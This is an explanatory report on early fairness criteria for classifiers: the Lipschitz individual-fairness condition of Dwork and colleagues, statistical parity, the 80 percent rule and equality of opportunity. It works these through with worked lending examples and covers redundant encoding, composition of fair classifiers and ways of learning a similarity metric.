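# Fairness through awareness, disparate impact removal and equality of opportunity: three early fairness criteria for classifiers

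## Classifiers, protected groups and the rates that fairness criteria compare

Algorithmic fairness is the field of computer science concerned with whether automated decisions, such as approving a loan or inviting an applicant to an interview, disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age or a similar trait. Developers usually fit the program that makes these decisions to records of past cases. Testing such a program for fairness requires a condition that it either meets or fails. Several plausible conditions exist, and the same program often meets some and fails others.

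Three papers published between 2011 and 2016 each proposed a formal condition of this kind. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) required that two people who are alike for the purpose of a decision have nearly the same chance of each outcome. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) started from the US 80 percent rule, under which a disadvantaged group should succeed at least four fifths as often as the other group. It turned this rule into a test of how well the other features in a data set predict a person's group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) required that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

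### From features to a decision

A bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. For each past customer, it has features X (income, existing debts and years in the current job) and a recorded outcome Y, which is 1 if the customer repaid and 0 if the customer defaulted. A learning algorithm fits a formula to these records that turns a new applicant's features into a score R, which is higher for people who seem more likely to repay. The bank picks a threshold t and approves everyone who scores above it. The decision Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is 1 if R > t and 0 otherwise. The classifier is the whole rule that turns features into a decision.

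A stands for the protected attribute, the trait on which the decision should not discriminate. A = 0 marks the disadvantaged group and A = 1 the other group. Hardt and colleagues use the same letters as this report, but Feldman and colleagues write X for the protected attribute and Y for the features, which can confuse anyone who reads the papers side by side.

A lender should choose its threshold according to how much each kind of mistake costs. *Classification*, a textbook chapter, explains that if lending to someone who defaults costs a bank as much as turning away someone who would repay, the bank should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above one half. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan should set a higher threshold. Hardt and colleagues worked with US credit scores, for which lenders commonly use a cutoff of 620 on prime-rate loans. In their data,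 that cutoff corresponds to an 18 percent default rate. It is the right cutoff if a bad loan costs the lender 82/18, or about four and a half, times as much as turning away a good customer.

### Two confusion matrices and four rates

Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 200 past customers, 100 from each group, whose outcomes it knows. The features do not include A. The score is the estimated chance of repayment and, for simplicity, is either 0.8 or 0.2. The estimates are accurate in both groups, where 80 percent of the people who scored 0.8 and 20 percent of those who scored 0.2 repaid. The groups differ only in how many people scored 0.8, which is 80 in group A = 1 and 50 in group A = 0.

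With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves the high scorers and rejects the rest. Of the 80 people it approves in group A = 1, 64 repaid and 16 defaulted. The other cells in the table work the same way. A table like this, which crosses decisions with outcomes, is called a confusion matrix, and each group has its own.

| | A = 1, repaid (Y = 1) | A = 1, defaulted (Y = 0) | A = 0, repaid (Y = 1) | A = 0, defaulted (Y = 0) |
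|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 64 | 16 | 40 | 10 |
| Rejected (Ŷ = 0) | 4 | 16 | 10 | 40 |

Nearly every criterion in this literature that compares groups can be computed from these eight numbers, and four rates do most of the work.

| Rate | What it measures | Group A = 1 | Group A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that repaid | 68/100 = 0.68 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the bank approves | 80/100 = 0.80 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
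| True positive rate | Share of repayers that the bank approves | 64/68 = 0.94 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share of defaulters that the bank approves | 16/32 = 0.50 | 10/50 = 0.20 |

The base rate is a property of the records and doesn't depend on any classifier. In real data, it often differs between groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates it for several data sets that fairness researchers reuse. In the German credit data, a file of 1,000 loan applicants, 73 percent of applicants over 25 have a good credit record, compared with 58 percent of younger ones. In the Adult data, 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earn more than $50,000 a year.

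The other three rates depend on what the bank does. It refuses 20 percent of creditworthy applicants in group A = 0 and about 6 percent of those in group A = 1. It also approves half of the eventual defaulters in group A = 1, but only a fifth of those in group A = 0. Four out of five approved applicants repay in each group, so a loan officer who checked only that rate would see no difference between the groups. Whether the table looks even-handed therefore depends on which rate one compares.

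"Positive" here always means the good outcome, repayment. *Classification* notes that people who build default-prediction models commonly label default as the positive class, which swaps false positives and false negatives and causes much confusion.

### Why leaving out the protected attribute does not work

The bank in the example never looked at A, but three of its rates were still unequal. Ignoring race or sex in this way is many people's first idea of a fair classifier, and is called fairness through unawareness, or blindness. In *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) do not count this restriction on inputs as a fairness notion, because knowing that a classifier satisfies it is not enough to tell whether its predictions are fair.

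A more serious problem is that other features can also reveal group membership, which computer scientists call redundant encoding. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the standard example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans. The data do not mention skin colour, but postcode correlates with racial origin. Lenders exploited such encodings long before machine learning. Dwork and colleagues' catalogue of abuses includes redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour, as a well-known form of discrimination by redundant encoding.

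Deleting the postcode as well could remove information that legitimately bears on repayment, and the remaining features may still encode the protected attribute in combination. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) separates simple proxies, which are single features linked to the protected attribute, from complex proxies, which are sets of features linked to it only together. *Classification* uses a browsing history as its example. When that work was written, visits to pinterest.com were slightly more common among American women than men. This difference is far too small to identify anyone's gender, but a browsing history contains many clues of that strength.

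Features that each reveal little about a person's group can together reveal a lot. Suppose that each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean differs between two equally large groups by only 0.2 standard deviations, and that the features are independent within each group. With k such features, the best possible guess at a person's group is right with probability Φ(0.1√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 54 percent with one feature, 84 percent with a hundred and nearly 98 percent with four hundred. Deleting any one of the four hundred features would barely reduce it.

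Dwork and colleagues made the same point about social media. They wrote that deleting the fields in which a Facebook user states their sex and whom they are interested in "almost surely does not hide homosexuality", and cited an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends. If a classifier would have used the protected attribute to improve its accuracy, retraining it without that attribute will tend to produce much the same classifier, built from whichever remaining features encode the attribute, even if nobody intends this.

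Ceccon and colleagues measured how strongly the other features encode the protected attribute by training a second model to predict the attribute from those features. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in the Adult data, 0.79 for age in the German credit data, and 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. Unawareness therefore hides the protected attribute better in some data sets than in others.

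Another experiment in the same paper tests whether this matters. The researchers relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes in the training data as negative, trained ordinary classifiers without the protected attribute, and tested them on unaltered data. On Adult, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 0.08 with the original labels, 0.21 when a fifth of the high-earning women were relabelled, and 0.55 when all of them were. On COMPAS, where the other features reveal race only weakly, the gap did not change significantly, in part because the bad labels lowered the true positive rates of both groups. This is fairly direct evidence for the redundant-encoding argument. A classifier can reproduce a prejudice against women in its training labels only as far as its features separate women from men, and in Adult they do so very well.

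If a classifier is trained without gender, switching the gender on a test file cannot reveal whether other features act as proxies for it, because the prediction stays the same however well those features encode gender. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, ran this test on a credit classifier, found that no prediction changed, and wrongly took this as a sign that no other feature was serving as a proxy. A better check is to compare rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues did so on a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and found that, among people who did not default, a single race-blind cutoff of 620 left Black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people.

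### Statistical parity, and comparing groups or individuals

If controlling the inputs fails, the obvious alternative is to put a condition on the outputs. The simplest such condition is statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The bank does not satisfy this definition, because its approval rate is 0.50 for group A = 0 and 0.80 for group A = 1. To satisfy it, the bank would have to approve more people in group A = 0, fewer in group A = 1, or both. The definition doesn't use the features or the recorded outcome, so an auditor needs only a list of decisions and group memberships to check it.

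Dwork and colleagues also interpret statistical parity in terms of what a decision reveals. When selection rates are equal, an observer who learns that someone got a loan can infer nothing from it about that person's group. At the bank, the observer can infer something, because 80 of the 130 approved applicants, or 62 percent, come from group A = 1, which makes up half the pool. Under parity the figure would be 50 percent. Statistical parity therefore neutralises redundant encodings, since the decision reveals nothing about A even when the features do.

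All three papers position their criteria in relation to this condition. Dwork and colleagues consider it inadequate on its own, but work out when their own requirement implies it. Feldman and colleagues stay closest to it. Their 80 percent rule also compares selection rates, but it uses their ratio and allows some difference between them. The bank's ratio is 0.50/0.80, or 0.625, which fails the rule. Hardt and colleagues use the recorded outcome as well and compare the true positive rates, 0.80 and 0.94. A stricter version, equalized odds, also compares the false positive rates.

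Statistical parity, the 80 percent rule and equal true positive rates are all group criteria, because they compare an average over one group with an average over another. They can therefore miss unfairness between members of the same group. Suppose two applicants in group A = 0 both repaid, but the bank approved one and rejected the other. Swapping the two decisions would leave every cell of the confusion matrix, and therefore every rate, unchanged, so no group criterion can show whether the bank rejected the stronger applicant or the weaker one. Carey and Wu (2022) write in *The Fairness Field Guide* that statistical measures offer guarantees to the "average" member of a marginalised group, but none to any particular member.

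Dwork and colleagues' requirement is an individual criterion, which compares people two at a time and does not refer to group membership. A rule that satisfies it will avoid treating people differently by race or sex only if those traits are irrelevant to the task, so the textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes that protection as a byproduct of the definition. Consistency between individuals also does not guarantee similar group averages. The bank already gives everyone with the same score the same answer, but its selection rates are 30 percentage points apart. To check an individual criterion, an auditor also needs a measure of how similar two applicants are for the purpose of a loan, which a confusion matrix does not contain.

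## Fairness through awareness: treating similar people similarly

Group criteria give no guarantee to any particular applicant, and Dwork and colleagues wanted a criterion that does. They started from an old principle in ethics and law that like cases deserve like treatment. They made it precise by requiring that the measured difference in how a classifier treats two people never exceed the measured difference between those people.

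### The Lipschitz condition

The similarity metric d assigns any two people x and y a number d(x, y) that measures how different they are for the task at hand. The number is 0 for people who should be treated the same. The metric also obeys the triangle inequality, so d(x, z) is never more than d(x, y) + d(y, z) for any third person z. It may take the protected attribute into account, which is the "awareness" in the paper's title. Finding such a metric is the hardest practical problem with this criterion, so we assume for now that a regulator has published one.

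The classifier M is randomized. It gives each person a probability of each outcome, and a random draw then settles the decision Ŷ. M(x) stands for the probabilities that person x faces, and D for a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. M is fair if every pair of people satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

This is the Lipschitz condition. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) illustrates it with two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and come from the same high school. One has a less wealthy family, but the metric doesn't include wealth, so d(x, y) = 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one a 0.7 chance. The difference is 0.2, twenty times what the condition allows.

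M has to be randomized because hardly any yes-or-no rule satisfies the condition. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose estimated chance of repayment is above 0.5, and d is the difference between two applicants' estimates. Applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 are only 0.002 apart, but the first is certain to be rejected and the second is certain to be approved. More generally, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) show in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if the applicants form a continuum without gaps, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition give everyone the same answer. Randomizing lets the chance of approval rise gradually along the continuum.

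A drawback is that the condition equalises chances, not results. If two identical applicants each have a 50 percent chance and the bank draws separately for each, they will get opposite answers half the time. Ben-David and colleagues argue that an individual criterion should allow a small set of people to prove a violation. Two people are enough here, but if the classifier is randomised, they need to know both their probabilities, which applicants don't normally see.

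### Two ways to measure the difference in treatment

Dwork and colleagues offer two choices for D. Total variation distance is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

When the only outcomes are approval and rejection, this is simply the difference between two people's chances of approval. The other choice, the relative ℓ∞ metric, takes the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome and then its logarithm:

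D_∞(P, Q) = max over o of log max{P(o)/Q(o), Q(o)/P(o)}

The two measures can give very different distances. Chances of 1 and 2 percent have a total variation distance of 0.01, and so do chances of 50 and 51 percent. Under D_∞, the first pair is 0.69 apart, because one person's chance is double the other's, and the second pair is 0.02 apart.

Dwork and colleagues introduced D_∞ because total variation makes the metric awkward to scale. Total variation never exceeds 1, so whoever designs d has to put very similar people close to 0 and very dissimilar people close to 1. D_∞ has no upper limit, so two people count as similar if d is far below 1, and a large d imposes only a weak constraint. At d = 5, for example, one person's chance of a given outcome may be up to 148 times the other's. For the same d, D_∞ is stricter, since any classifier that satisfies the condition under D_∞ also satisfies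 it under total variation. Under D_∞, if one applicant has some chance of a loan, everyone at a finite distance from that applicant must have some chance too. The examples below use total variation.

Researchers still treat the Lipschitz condition as the standard form of individual fairness, and *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) calls it the canonical formulation. Some papers, such as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), multiply d by a constant L, which is equivalent to rescaling the metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) adds a small tolerance τ to the right-hand side, so even people at distance 0 may receive slightly different predictions.

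### Finding the fair classifier that costs least

Many classifiers satisfy the Lipschitz condition for a given metric, and the decision-maker may choose among them. A loss function L(x, o) measures how bad it is for the decision-maker to give outcome o to person x. Dwork and colleagues minimise the average expected loss, subject to the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people. The expected loss and the constraints are linear in the outcome probabilities, so this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

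Suppose three applicants a, b and c have distances d(a, b) = 0.2, d(b, c) = 0.3 and d(a, c) = 0.5. The lender wants to lend only to a. It loses 1 if it rejects a, 1 if it approves b and 1 if it approves c. If p_a, p_b and p_c are the three chances of approval, the total expected loss is

(1 − p_a) + p_b + p_c

Without a fairness condition, the lender approves a, rejects the others and has a total loss of 0. The fairness condition limits p_a to at most 0.2 more than p_b, so the first two terms of the loss add up to at least 0.8. The third term cannot be negative, so the total loss is at least 0.8.

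| Rule | p_a | p_b | p_c | Total loss | Satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Small chance for a | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Larger chances for a and b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Approve a for certain | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | Yes |

Two of the rules reach the minimum of 0.8. The lender has no reason to prefer either, but applicant a has a 20 percent chance of a loan under one and 50 percent under the other. Approving a for certain is worse for the lender than rejecting everyone, because the lender then has to give b and c good chances as well.

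The program needs a constraint for every pair of people, so it grows quickly. The 301,536 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied would produce about 45 billion pairs. The program also covers only the people in the data, while a lender keeps receiving new applications. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that a new person can be added without changing earlier decisions. If a classifier is fair for one set of people, the triangle inequality guarantees that some probability for the new person satisfies the condition with everyone already in the set. The resulting classifier is fair, but it may not minimize the expected loss for the enlarged set.

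Dwork and colleagues did not want to rely on the decision-maker's good faith. One of their examples is [x+1], an advertising network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, including one called "White Picket Fences". Capital One used the segment to decide which credit card to show a visitor. In the scheme Dwork and colleagues propose, the network holds the personal data and assigns the segments with a fair randomized classifier. Capital One can influence the assignment only through its loss function, and it sees only the resulting segment. However it uses the segment, two visitors' chances of seeing a given card will differ by no more than the distance between the visitors.

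### What a fair classifier may still do

The rule in the table that rejects everyone satisfies the condition perfectly because all three applicants get the same treatment. Fleisher uses a university that denies every application as a counterexample to the idea that fairness means treating similar people similarly. In another of his cases, a system that predicts reoffending satisfies the condition, and its developers then raise everybody's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. He concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness. A lender who wants good borrowers has a reason not to reject everyone, but that reason is weak in the three-applicant example, where universal rejection raises the lender's loss by only 0.2 over the best fair rule.

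The condition is also the same whether a lender favours a or c, so a violation does not show which of them the classifier wronged. Ben-David and colleagues think a meaningful individual criterion should identify that person, since a plaintiff in a discrimination case has to demonstrate a harm. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, adds that the condition limits differences in treatment but never requires a classifier to treat dissimilar people differently, which he finds at least as compelling as treating similar people similarly. If women reoffend much less often than men, a system that predicts similar rates for both seems unfair to women, but the Lipschitz condition does not rule it out.

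These objections count against the condition as a full definition of fairness. Dwork and colleagues defend it mainly by comparison with statistical parity, which allows some abuses that the condition prevents.

### Three cases against statistical parity

Dwork and colleagues describe three situations in which two groups have equal selection rates but the result is still plainly unfair to individuals.

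"Fairness Through Awareness" calls the first one reduced utility. Suppose that in group A = 0 the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in group A = 1 it is the other way round. An organisation that wants talented people, but knows only the culture of group A = 1, recruits from finance. It can take equal shares of both groups and still pick the less talented people from group A = 0. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership. A metric that takes it into account can place a talented engineer from one group close to a talented financier from the other.

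In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision maker deliberately selects badly from one group. In the earlier example, a bank has 100 applicants in each group, and 80 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers repay. The bank could approve 50 of the 80 high scorers in group A = 1 and all 50 low scorers in group A = 0. Both selection rates are 0.50, so statistical parity holds. But 40 of those approved in group A = 1 repay, compared with only 10 in group A = 0, and the bank can cite that record as a reason not to lend to group A = 0 in future. The Lipschitz condition forbids this if applicants with equal scores are at distance 0, because the bank approves low scorers in one group and rejects them in the other.

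This outcome can occur without anyone intending it. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer who hires people in the order they apply and stops at a fixed number of men and a fixed number of women. If the best men and the weakest women happen to apply first, the employer hires them and still meets its parity target.

The third case, subset targeting, is possible because parity for a group does not imply parity for its subgroups. An advertiser can show a product to the members of group A = 0 who are likely to want it and to the members of group A = 1 who are not. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, but almost everyone who clicks on it belongs to group A = 0, so a click reveals group membership. Similarly, an advertiser who must keep parity for people with HIV but wants to reach those with AIDS can show them the advertisement more often and other people with HIV less often, so that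 the group's overall rate stays the same.

### When the condition implies equal selection rates

Dwork and colleagues still saw value in statistical parity. They found that whether the Lipschitz condition produces it automatically depends on how far apart the two groups are under the metric.

Each group can be pictured as a pile of sand with a total weight of 1, spread over the positions its members occupy. The earthmover distance between the groups is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the weight of the sand moved times the distance it travels. At the bank, 80 percent of group A = 1 and 50 percent of group A = 0 are high scorers, so 30 percent of the sand has to move between the low and high positions. If these positions are at distance 1, the earthmover distance is 0.30. If d is instead the difference between the scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the positions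 are 0.6 apart and the earthmover distance is 0.18.

By the theorem, the largest gap in selection rates that any Lipschitz classifier can produce equals the earthmover distance, provided that no two people are more than 1 apart. If high and low scorers are 1 apart, the bank's existing rule reaches this maximum, with selection rates of 0.80 and 0.50. If they are 0.6 apart, that rule violates the Lipschitz condition. The bank could instead approve all high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers, which gives selection rates of 0.88 and 0.70 and a gap of 0.18, the maximum at that distance.

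The gap cannot be larger because any way of moving the sand matches members of one group with members of the other, and the chances of approval within each match differ by at most the distance between the two people. The gap between the group averages is therefore at most the average distance over all matches, and the plan with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. Dwork and colleagues used linear programming duality to show that some classifier reaches this limit. Finding the classifier with the largest gap and finding the plan with the smallest average distance are dual linear programs, so they have the same optimal value.

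The requirement that distances be at most 1 matters because chances cannot differ by more than 1. If the bank's two positions were 5 apart, the earthmover distance would be 1.5, but the gap still could not exceed 0.30. In such cases, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap, but not an exact one. It is also an upper limit under D_∞, where Dwork and colleagues left the exact limit open.

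The theorem is most useful when the groups are close together, because then every fair classifier gives them nearly equal selection rates, whatever the decision-maker wants. Their example of the opposite case is a population in which group A = 0 makes up 10 percent. In a population of 1,000, that gives these numbers:

| | Low cluster | High cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A = 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
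| Group A = 1 | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose people form two tight clusters that are far apart and reflect credit scores. A lender advertises a good loan to the high cluster and a worse loan to the low cluster. The low cluster contains 90 percent of group A = 0 and 10 percent of group A = 1. If the clusters are at distance 1, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8. The lender's plan satisfies the Lipschitz condition, yet 10 percent of group A = 0 and 90 percent of group A = 1 see the good offer, a gap equal to the earthmover distance.

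That could be defensible, because people who are more likely to repay get better terms. But a lender hostile to group A = 0 could replace the worse offer with an insulting message that drives customers away. The lender would lose most of its business with group A = 0 and keep most of it with group A = 1, and every pair of people would still satisfy the condition. With a metric like this one, individual fairness does not prevent something close to redlining.

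### Fair affirmative action

Imposing statistical parity on top of the Lipschitz condition works poorly in this population because it forces the lender to treat all 1,000 people alike. If everyone in a cluster must have the same chance of seeing the good offer, the two groups' averages can be equal only if the two clusters have equal chances. Suppose the lender loses 1 for each person who sees the advertisement meant for the other cluster. It then loses least by showing everyone the good offer, for a total loss of 180.

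Dwork and colleagues therefore keep parity and relax the Lipschitz condition between members of different groups. Their construction, which they call fair affirmative action, has two steps:

1. Match each member of group A = 0 with a probability distribution over members of group A = 1. Taken together, the matches must cover group A = 1 evenly, the total distance must be as small as possible, and the matching must itself satisfy the Lipschitz condition within group A = 0.
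2. Solve the fairness linear program for group A = 1 alone, with a loss function that also counts the losses on the people matched to each member. Each member of group A = 0 then receives the treatment of a match drawn at random from their distribution.

In the example, the 10 members of group A = 0 in the high cluster match with members of group A = 1 in the high cluster. The 90 in the low cluster cannot all have low-cluster matches because only 10 percent of group A = 1 is there, so each has a low-cluster match with probability 1/9 and a high-cluster match with probability 8/9. The lender shows the good offer to the high cluster of group A = 1 and the worse offer to its low cluster, so 90 percent of each group sees the good offer. The lender's expected loss is 80 instead of 180.

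The drawback of this construction is that it can treat similar people in different groups differently, although the Lipschitz condition still holds in full within each group. A person in the low cluster sees the good offer with probability 8/9 if they belong to group A = 0, and never if they belong to group A = 1, even though the distance between the two is essentially zero. Dwork and colleagues prove that such violations are limited on average. Each member of group A = 0 has a largest violation, which is the most by which the difference in treatment between them and any member of group A = 1 exceeds the distance between the two. The average of these largest violations is at most the average distance between people and their matches, which here is 0.8, so the guarantee is weak when the groups are this far apart.

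A simpler method would impose parity and drop the cross-group constraints without matching anyone. A lender could then carry out the self-fulfilling prophecy by showing the good offer to the 90 low-cluster members of group A = 0 and withholding it from the 10 in the high cluster. Matching by distance makes this much less likely. Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the metric. If one group has had less access to education or money, the original metric may not reflect potential that its members had no chance to develop. The new metric should then place the strongest members of that group close to the strongest members of the other.

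### Differential privacy and the price of fairness

The Lipschitz condition generalises differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers a database gives. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of e^ε. This is the Lipschitz condition under D_∞, with databases in place of people and a distance of ε for each record that differs.

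Dwork and colleagues used the connection to borrow the exponential mechanism, a standard privacy technique that is faster than the linear program. It gives each person the treatment of a randomly chosen member of the population, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. The loss is the distance between the two people. It depends on the doubling dimension, the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the metric space. If k is fixed and people are not packed too closely together, the average loss stays below a constant for any population size, but that constant grows at least exponentially with k. In some metric spaces, every classifier that satisfies the condition under D_∞ has an average loss at least proportional to k, so a metric that distinguishes people along many independent dimensions can make a large loss unavoidable.

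### Combining fair classifiers

The analogy with privacy fails when classifiers are combined. If someone runs several differentially private analyses on the same data, the privacy losses at most add up. Dwork and Ilvento found that fair classifiers do not combine as safely.

The problem is worst when classifiers for different tasks compete for the same person. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement, and a household goods company always outbids an employer. Two users are equally qualified for the job, so their distance for that task is 0, and the employer bids for each with probability 0.5. The goods company bids for the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, which is fair under its own metric because their shopping habits differ. The first user then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.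 Their chances differ even though they are equally qualified and each company's classifier is fair. Dwork and Ilvento proved that, for any two tasks whose metrics contain some distance strictly between 0 and 1, there are fair classifiers that violate the fairness condition when they compete, whatever rule decides which task wins when both select the same person.

They also simulated 100 students whom a university could invite to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch held at the same time. Linear programs like those described above produced a fair classifier for each event. When the seminar always took priority, the chances of a pizza invitation violated the condition for 23 percent of pairs. When pizza took priority, the chances of a seminar invitation violated it for about 20 percent. The largest violation in a run averaged 0.35 in one case and 0.39 in the other, so a small tolerance like τ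 would not solve the problem.

Combining classifiers for the same task does less damage to fairness. Suppose two colleges each admit one student with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and the students are 0.49 apart under the metric. Their chances of getting into at least one college are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the gap grows to 0.73. With two colleges the gap can at most double, and with many it shrinks again as both students approach certain admission. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, a 2020 follow-up, draws the same contrast, describing repeated decisions on one task as degrading gracefully and competition between tasks as arbitrarily bad.

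In practice, the number of applications is often in the range where the gap is still too wide. If two applicants' chances at each college are 0.1 and 0.5 and the distance between the applicants is 0.4, two to eight applications each would violate the condition.

A fair classification can also lead to unfair outcomes when the number of places is limited. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a bank that fairly sorts applicants into bins by their chance of repayment and shows its loan officers only the bins. The officers' software lists the applications alphabetically by surname, and the money runs out before the end of the list. Adams and Alvarez then have a better chance of getting a loan than Zhang and Zou in the same bin. The guarantee that covered Capital One does not apply, because the outcome depends on an applicant's position in the list as well as on the bin. Processing the applications in random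 order solves this.

For competing tasks, Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one task at random for each person, with the same odds for everyone, and running only that task's classifier. This preserves fairness for every task and requires no cooperation between the companies. In the simulation, however, it cut the value of the invitations by about half, and raising every student's chance of an invitation by 10 percent still left a loss of about 40 percent.

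Group criteria have the same weakness. Suppose the goods company bids aggressively for new mothers, and the employer notices that its advertisement reaches too few women. The employer can make its figures for men and women match by bidding more for women in general, but the goods company still outbids it for new mothers, so the additional advertisements go to women without young children. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would reveal this.

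## Where the similarity metric comes from

The discussion so far has assumed that a regulator has published the similarity metric d. Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying this assumption was "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. Ideally, d would capture how similar people truly are for the task. Where nobody knows this, they would accept the best approximation society can agree on, provided it is public and open to revision. They expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one.

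"Fairness through awareness" also notes that many institutions already use a rough metric. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and some colleges combine grades with test scores. Machine learning could help to build distances between members of the same group, but comparing people across groups may take human insight, so the paper suggests metric labeling. The designer first builds a metric for group A = 1, then assigns each member of group A = 0 to the member of A = 1 whom knowledgeable people consider their equivalent. In the earlier recruiting example, a talented engineer would be matched with a talented financier.

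A panel of experts could also rate pairs of people, but 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. Dwork and colleagues left open how few ratings would be enough to approximate the metric. Most later work either uses questions that take less effort to answer or provides a weaker guarantee.

### Asking a human arbiter

A fair-minded person may recognise which applicants are similar without being able to write down a formula. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) builds a metric from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers easy questions about whether applicant a is more like b or more like c. The arbiter also answers harder questions by giving the distance between two applicants as a number, which few people are used to doing.

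Ilvento's method can safely underestimate distances, because a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with smaller distances also satisfies it with the true ones. Ilvento uses the term "submetric" for a metric that never overestimates a distance by more than a small error. The simplest submetric uses a single reference person r and sets the distance between x and y to |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|. By the triangle inequality, this is never more than the true distance d(x, y).

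To build it, the arbiter first answers easy questions until a computer can sort everyone by distance from r. For 1,000 applicants this takes at most about 9,000 questions. The arbiter then answers two hard questions, giving numerical distances from r for the first and last people in the list. If the two numbers are close, everyone in between gets the same distance. If not, the computer splits the list in half and repeats the step for each half. The number of hard questions grows only logarithmically with the number of applicants.

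The submetric loses detail. Two applicants who are both 0.4 from r have a submetric distance of 0, although their true distance could be as much as 0.8. A classifier must then treat them identically, which is fair but may be costly for the lender. Using more reference people and taking the largest of the resulting distances reduces the problem. To cover new applicants, Ilvento has to assume that an algorithm can learn from examples whether someone lies within a given distance of r.

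A submetric can also reverse the arbiter's comparisons, placing person a closer to c than to b when the arbiter considers a more similar to b. The Lipschitz condition permits this, but Ilvento shares Eva's concern that a classifier may treat dissimilar people alike. For example, a tax system would seem unfair if it charged the richest and the poorest the same rate and the middle class a different one.

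The basic method assumes that the arbiter always answers consistently. Ilvento also analyses a version in which the arbiter may call a comparison "too close to call" and make small numerical errors. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) goes further and treats the answers as random. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of how people choose between two options, in which answers are less predictable the closer the comparison is. The algorithm learns a metric from such answers to easy questions and has a proven performance guarantee. The work is still theoretical. The paper describes the missing metric as a long-standing barrier to using individual fairness in real settings.

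### Weaker guarantees that need less information

Even with a complete metric, a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people in a bank's training sample may violate it for other applicants. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, constructed a task for which a simple rule is both perfectly fair and perfectly accurate. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient algorithm required to be perfectly fair can do much better than guessing on that task.

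They therefore allow a few violations. If p_x is the chance that x is approved, and x and y are two people drawn at random from the population, approximate metric-fairness requires

Pr(|p_x − p_y| > d(x, y) + γ) ≤ α

Here γ is a small extra difference allowed for every pair, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed that allowance. This property does carry over from a large enough sample to the population, with slightly larger values of α and γ. Halving both increases requires a sample about sixteen times as large. Rothblum and Yona also give efficient algorithms for linear and logistic models, two common types of classifier.

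However, the violations can all fall on the same people. With 10,000 applicants and α = 0.01, a bank could treat 50 of them unfairly compared with everyone else and still pass. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect single individuals or small groups. This is a serious concession, because individual fairness was attractive mainly because it was meant to protect each applicant.

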